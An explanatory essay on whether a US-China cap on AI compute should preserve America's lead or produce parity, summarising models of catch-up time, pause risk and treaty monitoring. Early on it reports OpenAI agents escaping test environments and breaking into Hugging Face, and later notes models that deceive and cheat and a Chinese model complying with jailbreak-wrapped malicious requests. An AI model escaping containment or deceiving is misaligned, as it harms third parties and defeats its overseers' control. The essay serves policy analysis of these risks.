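# Under a Cap on AI Computing Power, Does a Leader's Margin or Parity Better Serve Safety?

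## What would a lead or parity mean under a cap on AI computing power?

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The United States has several times as much of it as China, the other leading AI power. Some researchers want the two countries to agree on a cap, an upper limit on the compute that each may use for AI, or for AI research alone. Any such agreement has to settle what happens to the American lead, which the limits could preserve or replace with parity. People who agree that AI development should slow down disagree about which would be safer.

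### Why limit compute

Supporters of a cap worry mainly about loss of control, in which developers build AI systems faster than they learn to make them safe and end up with systems they cannot direct or stop. AI companies already use their models to speed up research on the next ones, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) describes the fear that this loop will continue until progress outpaces people's ability to keep control. In one early failure, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for pacing, which means developing AI below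 full speed so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

Whether slowing down reduces the danger on balance depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of a pause between two rival powers, separates two sources of hazard. The hazard from having an AI model of a given capability in use builds up each month, while the hazard from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research lowers both, and what researchers learn early continues to lower them later. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but also spends more months exposed to the hazard of using models at that level.

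Although talent and ideas matter too, the limit is on chips mostly because inspectors can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, limits computing operations because recent advances have come mainly from more compute, and because operations are relatively easy to define and measure. It also helps that the best chips come from few suppliers. China's top developers still rely primarily on chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Gan describes how inspectors might check compliance under one proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

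A cap on chips does much less to stop new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged past improvements in AI algorithms and found that even a limit of eight H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute) would have blocked only about half of them. A country that is behind could therefore keep gaining through better methods while both countries' chip counts stayed fixed.

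The effect of a cap also depends on which compute it covers. A developer splits its compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A cap on total compute constrains all three. A cap on research compute alone, which Lifland (2026) prefers in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would let companies keep selling the models they already have.

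### Measuring a lead

People use "lead" for at least four different quantities. The compute ratio compares the two countries' stocks of AI chips, weighted by each chip's effectiveness. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best models are at a given moment, on tests or an index. The raw lead is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

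Raw lead and catch-up time differ in Gan's model, where a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it gains from the leader's knowledge by reading, imitating or stealing. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The gain from diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap, so the last stretch depends much more on the follower's own research, which is slow.

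If that follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even though it would still be six months behind. Catch-up time also shrinks if chips keep accumulating while research is paused. Two years into a pause, it has fallen from 12 months to 5.74, although neither country's capability has changed. A cap on chips, unlike a pause in research, would presumably prevent that decline.

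Gan took both the six months and the 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rate of diffusion to them, so the doubling is an input. The 4.4 and the 5.74 are outputs, so any errors in the inputs carry over to them. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it follows from the assumption that there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Research speed also increases more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, making its research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5. Gan also assumes a square-root relationship, in which four times the research compute doubles the pace.

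Scott Alexander converts computing power into time differently in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have trailed by less than that. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a US House committee that the smaller gap probably reflects a mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Most of these are forms of diffusion or ways around export controls, and an agreement could affect both.

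### Where the United States and China stand

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute cluster around 9 to 1. In April, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) estimated that the ratio was likely between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. On 29 October, Parrack put it at about 9 to 1. The most recent estimate, in Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 12 November), is lower, at roughly 7 to 1. The lower figure is not good evidence of a trend, because nobody outside China knows how many chips the country has, and analysts have to guess at factory output, imports, smuggling and how long chips last. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that the Chinese firm Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

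The US lead over China is far larger in new production of AI computing power than in installed stock. David Feith's 2026 testimony, posted by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States. The gap in installed stock is smaller because China holds many American chips, bought or smuggled. Policy can also shift the ratio in China's favor. A US rule from January 2026 lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, a limit that Phillips-Robins and Tan consider probably too generous. If a cap held both countries at the levels they had reached, the date it took effect would therefore matter a good deal.

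Estimates of the capability lag vary much more. In late 2022 some experts put the United States three years or more ahead. By April 2026 Chan described a lag of "several months or more". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the lead seemed to shrink from months to weeks in July, after new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Wang's November estimate is six to nine months, and on 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a possible lag of up to nine months.

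All of these are raw leads, measured in months. *US vs China*, a web page that reproduces figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American models only 2.7 percentage points ahead on test scores in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A gap of a few points can still take months to close, so the two kinds of figure are compatible.

No one has measured catch-up time, because doing so would require a leader to stop. The only numbers so far come from models like Gan's.

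A lead measured in months is also less secure than a lead in chips. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by stealing the files that contain a trained model or by copying algorithmic secrets. Nobody can copy a data center that way, so an agreement meant to preserve a lead would be much more secure if it preserved a lead in compute. Even that lead would be worth less than it appears if models and algorithmic secrets kept leaking.

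### Parity in what?

The word "parity" is similarly ambiguous. Two countries have parity in compute when they have about the same amount of AI hardware, and parity in capability when their best models are about equally good. They have parity in vulnerability when each could wreck the other's AI program and neither could prevent it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence, relies on this third kind of parity.

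A country can have a lead or parity in one measure of computing power without having it in the others. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to nuclear weapons, where the smaller power needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. On that reasoning, China can match the largest American training runs by concentrating its chips, even with far fewer in total. The paper's example is a run on about 100,000 processors, the size of an xAI cluster in Memphis. This may not last, because if current trends hold, training a single leading model will take millions of processors by 2030, and a small total stock would then be an obstacle.

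Even if their models were equally capable, China and the United States would not have equal capacity to use them. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research. The United States could match that research effort and have 8.5 units left to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces. Parrack points out that this is 17 times the half unit China would have left. A cap that covered only research compute could produce parity in capability without reducing this difference.

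Vulnerability depends on how well each country can reach the other's data centers, by hacking or by missile, and how well it can hide or defend its own. A country that is well behind in chips and models might still be no more vulnerable than its rival.

### Ways to write the cap

Most possible caps follow one of four formulas. A freeze holds each country at the compute it has when the agreement begins. An equal ceiling sets the same limit for both countries. A fixed ratio sets the two limits in an agreed proportion, such as nine to one. Headroom sets limits above current levels so that both countries can add compute.

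*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit on training computation that nobody may exceed. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. They cap any single training run equally for everyone, but they don't cap how much computing power a country may own.

Some people in Washington support a fixed ratio, but as export policy rather than as part of a treaty. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants the United States to approve chip sales to China only while the ratio of American to Chinese data-center compute is at least 10 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. Under both proposals, the United States would set the ratio alone by deciding how many chips to sell.

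As of December 2026, the two countries' talks on AI have not produced a compute cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and notes that they depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained.

### The two views

People who want a cap to preserve the leader's margin argue that a country well ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and still be ahead afterwards. They say its restraint is also more dependable, because a rival that secretly resumed research would have to close the whole gap before it became a threat, leaving time to notice and respond.

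People who want parity think the leader's margin is itself dangerous. The trailing country may fear that the leader will soon be able to impose its will, which gives it a reason to race to catch up or to attack. In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war if American AI development continues. If the two countries are evenly matched, or equally able to wreck each other's programs, each has less to gain by racing ahead and less to fear from holding back.

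## How does a lead buy time for safety work?

The argument for keeping a lead begins with what researchers could do with more time. Amodei thinks that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have dangerous behavior to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

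*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Past that point, he argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead. They would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if they got through them, could dominate democracies militarily.

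On this view, a leader can slow down and use the months of its lead for safety and security work, as long as it speeds up again before the follower catches up.

Bauschard doubts that arriving second would be as bad as Amodei supposes, because a country needs minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as better models to produce armed drones. If he is right, a leader can spend somewhat more time on safety work than the length of its lead, since a country that fell a little behind in models would not lose everything.

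### Making the lead longer

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already argued for a longer lead in its May policy paper *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic thinks the longer lead is achievable because an advantage in compute compounds. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements to its algorithms. As AI models do more of the research themselves, it can also run more automated researchers. The estimate of 12 to 24 months depends on cutting off Chinese developers' access to smuggled and rented American chips and stopping them from distilling American models.

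Anthropic also expects a longer lead to make people more careful. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

In the good scenario Anthropic described in May, the lead gives democracies breathing room to set rules and norms for AI. American developers keep pulling ahead in that scenario, so they are not using the lead to slow down, and Anthropic did not propose that they should.

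The value of a lead also depends on when transformative AI arrives. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* starts its critique with Anthropic's assumption that transformative AI is two years away and that only actions within that window therefore count. If the transition takes longer, China has more time to build up its own chip industry, and a lead secured in 2028 could shrink before it is most useful.

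In September Amodei called for pacing and, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers elsewhere. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) urged the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while still maintaining export controls. Some people fear that any slowdown helps China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. A compute cap that preserved the American margin would achieve part of what export controls do, but by agreement, and it would also limit the United States.

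Parrack adds that a leader with more compute could regain some of the lead it gave up. An American lab that does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart could let the gap narrow while it worked on safety and security, then pull away again. But at that speed, a leader that had lost its whole lead would need almost 13 months to get six months ahead again, and longer if the follower was copying it.

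Parrack also suggests that pacing may not slow a developer much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier developer might have avoided them. These setbacks show that haste can waste time, but one company's experience over a few months is too little evidence that it usually does.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan derives the catch-up time from the follower's two sources of progress. In the simplest version of the model, capability is a single number. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion, or copying, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap G then shrinks each month by

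a + δG.

Solving for the gap after t months gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which takes

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of copying's contribution to that of the follower's own research on the day the leader stops. If u is 4, copying contributes four times as much.

The raw lead depends on the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at a + δG₀ per month, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

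T / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A follower that copied nothing would have a ratio of 1, so it would take as long as the raw lead to catch up. In the example, the raw lead is six months and catching up takes 12, so the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. The follower closes half the gap in a little under four months and the other half in about eight more.

The estimate that copying must supply about 80 percent of the follower's early progress is sensitive to the raw lead. If catching up takes 12 months, the share rises to 94 percent with a raw lead of four months and falls to 58 percent with a raw lead of eight.

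A leader does not have to stop completely, and Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In Gan's model, a leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because copying cannot put the follower ahead. In the six-month example, that minimum is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. The lead still shrinks, though. By the same formulas, if the leader dropped to half speed, the gap would settle at 37 percent of its original size and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

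China is probably a stronger follower than the one in Gan's main example, which does its own research at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at equal capability. That pace corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, a ratio of about 60 to one. The real ratio is about nine to one. Under the square-root rule, that would put the follower's research at a third of the leader's pace, and Parrack's comparison of individual labs would put it at more than half. Gan also models followers that do more research and less copying, with the same six-month lag. A follower at 27 percent of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42 percent catches up in 7.6 months. A six-month lead would therefore more plausibly buy eight or nine months than a year.

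### What a pause does to the risk

To convert months into risk, Gan follows both countries through a dangerous stretch of development, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader going at full speed, with half its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety research, gets through in 18 months. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models make research faster, so the second half of the distance takes only about three months.

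Each month carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, from the hazards of using a model and of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both hazards by e^(−S). A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both hazards at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what they would have been. A leader with no rival and no slowdown has a 75 percent total chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the distance.

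Adding a follower that races, and whose safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's, produces the following results.

| What the two countries do (Gan's model) | Leader's pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | None | 80% |
| Leader pauses and uses all its compute to serve customers | 12 months | 71% |
| Leader pauses and moves its capability compute to safety research | 12 months | 29% |
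| Same, but the follower copies at half the rate | 12 months | 25% |
| Same, with the longer pause that slower copying allows | 15.2 months | 18% |

Most of the benefit depends on how the leader uses the pause. A year in which it only sells access to existing models lowers the risk by nine percentage points, while a year of intensive safety research lowers it by 51. The 29 percent case uses up the entire lead, since the leader restarts just as the follower draws level. The leader then pulls away again because its research is much faster. It would be less certain to do so against a stronger follower.

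Slower copying holds the follower back during the pause and also lets the leader pause for longer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, Gan's rough stand-in for chip restrictions, helps less and leaves the risk at 24 percent. But the two interventions differ in size. In the simple version of the model, cutting either copying or the follower's own research by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

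Gan describes the model's inputs as illustrative, so none of these percentages is a forecast. Several inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the 18 months and the 75 percent as an example, and guessed that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead. Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce that reduction. The model therefore shows what follows from that assumption once there is a rival, but it provides no evidence that a year of safety work would reduce the risk that much.

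The results also depend on speed. When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, a leader acting alone does best by starting its pause around month 15, which lowers the risk to 49 percent, from 87 percent if both race.

The table's results depend even more on Gan's assumption that the first country to complete the dangerous stretch ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to intervene defensively. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent if both race. The follower's own safety then matters most. The 94 percent falls to 62 if the follower learns about safety twice as fast, at the leader's normal rate, and to 47 if it keeps its slower research but adopts half of what the leader learns. A leader's extra year protects everyone only if the leader can stop the follower from causing a catastrophe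 or get it to use what the leader has learned.

Some evidence supports the assumption that the follower is less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But these findings concern openness and protection against misuse, and a developer could do badly on both and still keep control of its systems.

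### Would a leader spend its lead?

The argument fails if the leader doesn't use its months of lead, and so far companies have used very few. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, but its research continues. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate.

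Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland expects more from this promise, estimating that if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

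The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

A single company can't easily do more. Several competing developers share the American lead over China, and one that slows down alone loses ground to the others long before it loses any to China. Amodei's September plan therefore calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, which he says would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Outsiders can't easily judge how willing Anthropic is to give up its own advantage. Amodei says it has often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for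 its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes.

A deeper disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could add years or possibly decades.

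Lifland and his colleagues would also use up the lead, but to negotiate with China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the lead has to last only until the two countries reach an agreement, not until the safety problem is solved.

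### Does leading speed up the follower?

A follower that copies the leader speeds up when the leader does. In Gan's model, a leader that sprints gives the follower more to copy every month. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about real companies, arguing that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

Poor security makes this effect stronger. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project suggests that pacing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could produce a larger lead at the capability levels where it matters most. Parrack also wants part of the lead used to improve security, for much the same reason. From a purely national point of view, this may be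 the best use of a slowdown, since it protects the remaining months of the lead.

Amodei sees a version of the problem among companies. Anthropic hopes to set an example of safe development that competitors will feel pressure to match, and he thinks this works better when the company is ahead. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Withholding technology to preserve a lead could also backfire. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats the American chip controls as a cautionary tale. It says the gap in AI narrowed over three years of tightening, and that the attempt to deny China chips may have sped this up. Its evidence includes the rise of Chinese open models from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

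That figure measures popularity among OpenRouter's customers, who may choose Chinese models because they are cheap, so it is weak evidence of who has the most capable ones. Estimates from this November again put the Chinese lag at six to nine months. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, which would mean the controls leaked. It also points out that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of compute as a main constraint. The controls could have both slowed Chinese developers and encouraged them to be more inventive. Restricting chips while models and methods leak has not produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

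### When slowing down raises the risk

In Gan's model, some domestic slowdowns make the leader's own program safer but the world less safe. Two examples are a monthly risk ceiling, which slows the leader just enough to keep its danger in any month under a fixed limit, and a lag rule, which lets developers use a model for AI research only when it is some months old. For the leader considered alone, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag rule lowers it to 68 percent. When a follower is racing, the chance of a catastrophe in either program rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the lag rule.

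The reason is that both rules slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when its models are very capable and each month is dangerous. The follower uses those months to catch up, so two highly capable programs run at once, and one of them has had much less safety research. The follower's program contributes 13 percentage points of the total risk in a full-speed race, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag rule.

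In August the AI Futures Project argued that a slowdown is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greatest and researchers have the most capable AI to help them. It considered a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, to be the best regime if governments could run it competently. That reasoning holds for a leader that has no close rival or has an agreement with one, but Gan's result suggests that a leader acting alone should slow down earlier.

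Amodei's proposed waiting period is a kind of lag rule, so it raises the same worry. But it is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, which gives a follower less time to catch up.

Fixed limits on research compute do better. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its compute to capability research, 25 percent to safety and the rest to serving customers throughout, the risk falls to 41 percent, because the delay is spread over the whole period. Cutting capability research to 0.85 percent, about the least that keeps the leader in front, raises the risk to 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower. Even at 5 percent, the follower's program accounts for 31 of the 41 points, and a limit that binds only the leader does little to reduce those.

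## Is an agreement easier to keep when one side is ahead?

An agreement would restrain the follower as well as the leader, but each country would worry that the other was cheating. The Center for American Progress reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, rejected the idea of a pause because he expected China to continue anyway.

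People who want to preserve a margin think it answers this worry because the leader could risk signing if it had time to notice a breakout, meaning a secret return to research, and restart its own program. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. It estimates the current lead at about eight months and thinks better policy could, in the best case, extend it to more than two years.

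### What an agreement adds

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent if both countries take part and 29 percent if only the leader does. An agreement therefore helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months, when the follower catches up. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause.

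These figures again assume that the first country to complete the dangerous stretch ends the danger from both countries. If the follower also completes it, the risk is 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause, against 99 percent in a race, because the follower leaves the pause having learned less about safety and then develops dangerous systems at full speed. A pause therefore protects people much less if nothing governs what the follower does afterward.

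Either way, an agreement has to last longer than the leader could have paused alone, or it adds very little.

### Deterring a breakout

The response window is the time a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it succeeds. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting. A leader six months ahead of a follower that mostly copies therefore has a window of up to 12 months.

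To find out whether 12 months is enough, Gan models the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two would split evenly in a contested race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

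| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never answers | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Each would get 2.5 if both held back.

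Monitoring changes this by giving the other country a chance to respond. Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts, since racing pays it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the cheater also ends up with 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

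3.2 e^(−mw) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

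With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater that fails loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and 51 percent of the time even if both countries spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring. Holding the chance of success to one in ten would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and would cost more than three times what either country gains. A margin makes restraint dependable here only by making cheating a bad bet, so a government that doubts its rival calculates this way would want much more monitoring.

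Even if an agreement is possible, the countries may not reach one. If each expects the other to cheat, racing is still the best response for both, however good the monitoring is.

### Why the window shrinks

If chips keep accumulating during a pause, the side that is behind needs less time to catch up, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's example, a country that breaks out after two years has 16 times the compute it had at the start and does its own research four times as fast.

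| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Month 18.9 is well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

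How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, it holds through month 31.8, and at double the price it never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the agreement ends at month 10.9. The two countries can also make the agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's illustration it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

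A cap that held total compute fixed would make the window longer at the start and stop it from shrinking. Even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. A cap on research compute alone would not help in this way, because a country could switch the chips it bought for serving customers to secret research.

Better algorithms could still speed up a breakout by getting more out of the same chips, much as buying more chips would. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would have to address compute, algorithms and data together, so that advances in one don't counteract limits on the others.

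### When the two countries are more alike

The 12-month window applies to a weak follower that gets most of its progress by copying. Gan finds that an agreement with a follower that has more compute ends earlier, because that follower relies more on its own research and closes the same six-month gap sooner.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Response window at the start (months) | Agreement holds until |
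|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

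China's research speed is about a third of the American pace, which falls between the second and third rows. On those rows, with monitoring at the baseline price, the agreement holds for 2.5 to 8 months. It would be almost pointless, because the leader could pause alone for longer than that before the follower caught up. At half the price, the windows in Gan's results imply that the agreement could hold until about month 18 against the stronger of these two followers and about month 24 against the weaker. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters more for the United States and China than in Gan's main example.

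An advantage in compute can substitute for a lead in time. Gan calculates that for an agreement to start at all, a follower that copies nothing must be 11.6 months behind if it has as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months behind if it has half as much, and 4.9 months behind if it has a quarter. By extrapolation, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would need to be only about three months behind.

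The formula becomes very simple if compute stops growing, as it would under a freeze. If the leader is L months ahead and the follower's research runs at a fraction κ of the leader's speed, the window is

w = L/κ.

With a six-month lead and a nine-to-one compute ratio, κ is a third and the window is 18 months. An equal ceiling would raise κ to 1 and cut the window to six months, just below the critical 6.89 months. Copying would shorten both windows, but the comparison shows how much time a leader gives up by agreeing to equal compute while it is still ahead in capability. This is the best argument I can find in the model for preserving a compute margin.

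Two countries with equal capability have no gap to close, so whichever cheats is ahead at once. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead gives little advantage. Gan asks how long a head start must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes nine months, an agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. If a breakout has to complete the whole 18-month stretch, the agreement holds until month 22.8, which is longer than in the main example.

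In the main example, the follower's breakout succeeds as soon as it passes the leader, but in that last result the cheater has to pull 18 months ahead. A follower held to the same standard would have to close the gap first and then pull 18 months ahead, so the result doesn't mean that equals are easier to police than a leader and a follower.

### When being ahead makes an agreement harder

The main example gives each country half of the control in a contested race, so their stakes are equal. A country with a large lead would probably win more than half. The follower would then be less interested in cooperating, because cooperation would preserve the same unequal shares.

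Gan calculates that if the leader would take 55 percent, the follower's payoff from mutual restraint falls from 2.5 to 2.32, while its payoff from a successful breakout stays at 3.2. The critical window rises to 8.94 months and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, the critical window is 11.15 months and the agreement ends at month 2.9. The leader, by contrast, gains more from cooperating as its share rises, so the two countries would disagree about how much to spend on monitoring.

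Gan changes one thing at a time and doesn't link a longer lead to a larger share of control, though in reality they would probably go together. Combining the two gives discouraging results for an agreement. Followers with research speeds like China's leave a window of 7.6 to 9.1 months. A leader that expected 55 percent of control would need 8.94 months, so an agreement would start with the weaker of them only by a narrow margin, and wouldn't start with the stronger. At 60 percent it would start with neither, unless monitoring became cheaper or the leader offered the follower something more.

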